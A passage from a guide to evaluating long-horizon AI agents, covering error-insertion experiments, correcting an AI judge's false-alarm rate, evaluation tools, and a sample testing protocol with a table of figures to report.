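Inserting errors at random shows whether an earlier error causes later ones. The evaluator saves a run partway through and makes two copies. In one copy she replaces an earlier correct result with a wrong one, and in the other she rewords that result but keeps it correct. Both copies have the same task, history and position, so u, v and f(t) cancel out. Over many such pairs, any reliable difference in later errors must come from the inserted errors.

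The experiment measures only the effect of errors the evaluator inserts. An agent's own errors may come with mistaken reasoning or changed files, so the inserted errors should match them in these respects. If many more errors follow the agent's own errors than follow well-matched inserted ones, bad runs probably explain much of the difference.

### Errors by the judge

When an AI judge labels each step, even a small rate of false alarms can exceed the agent's real error rate. Suppose the agent makes an error at 2% of steps, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of correct steps. It will flag 6.5% of all steps, and three quarters of the flags will be wrong. The evaluator can correct for this if she knows how reliable the judge is:

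$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{caught} - \text{false alarms}} = \frac{0.065-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.02$$

To estimate the two judge rates separately for early and late steps, she needs people to label a random sample of each. If the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8% in longer transcripts, the share of flagged steps will rise from 6.5% to 9.4% even though the agent is no worse.

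Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for human labels. Shen and colleagues had each judge read 20 runs three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 runs, and o3 for 5. Yet GPT-6 Astra was one of the judges that found mistakes in most of the successful runs, while o3 found them in only 3 of 10. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) has separate terms for the judge model, the wording of its prompt and repeated calls. More calls with the same judge and prompt average out only the variation between calls.

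### Tools

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from AISI, can run each task a chosen number of times and log the messages and tool calls. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search and group agent transcripts. It can help an evaluator find similar failures across hundreds of runs, but its results are labels from a model judge and need the same checks as any other judge's labels. With either tool, the evaluator should make sure that the logs contain the batch, the fingerprints and any open effects, and add whatever is missing.

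*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that can rebuild a run from its event log and start a new branch from any event. To test a changed setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the evaluator needs to rerun only the steps from 150 onwards.

### A small complete protocol

Suppose a company's agent will handle jobs of up to 500 steps. The following plan takes about 32,000 steps, not counting the probes.

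1. Choose 20 short tasks of about 40 steps and 8 long tasks of about 500 steps from the work the agent will do. Check that a correct solution passes each task and that doing nothing fails.
2. Run each short task eight times and each long task four times. Spread the runs over four days in shuffled order, and verify the starting state each time.
3. At ten points in every long run, ask about three fixed facts or rules, each on its own discarded copy.
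4. Save every long run at step 250, whether or not it later succeeds, and continue one copy to the end. If a run stops before step 250, count it as a pair with the same result twice.
5. From each saved state, also start two branches of 20 steps, one with an inserted error and one with a reworded correct result.
6. Settle every open effect or mark the outcome as unresolved. Have people label a random sample of the judged steps, half of them early and half late.

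The company should then report these figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| pass@1, pass^2 and pass^4, for short and long tasks separately | Success and cross-run inconsistency |
| New errors and wrong probe answers in each tenth of the long runs | Within-run inconsistency |
| Share of saved runs whose original and copy both succeed, minus pass^2 on the long tasks | How much of the outcome the first 250 steps settle, beyond differences between tasks |
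| Difference in new errors between the two 20-step branches | The effect of a visible error |
| Runs with each stop reason, and the failure rate with interruptions counted both ways | Failures caused by the harness or the provider |
| Share of real errors the judge caught and its false-alarm rate, early and late | Reliability of the labels |
| Number of unresolved outcomes and of runs that shared resources | Whether the scores are final and the runs separate |

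To calculate margins of error, the company should resample whole tasks, because runs of the same task resemble each other. Even if the runs were independent, 32 saved runs would give a margin of about 17 percentage points either way on the share in which both original and copy succeed. If all 32 long runs succeed, the average failure rate on those tasks could still be about 9%. The plan would easily detect an agent like Q that goes wrong late in every run. But to show that at most one long run in a hundred fails, the company would need about 300 long runs without a failure, or 150,000 steps.
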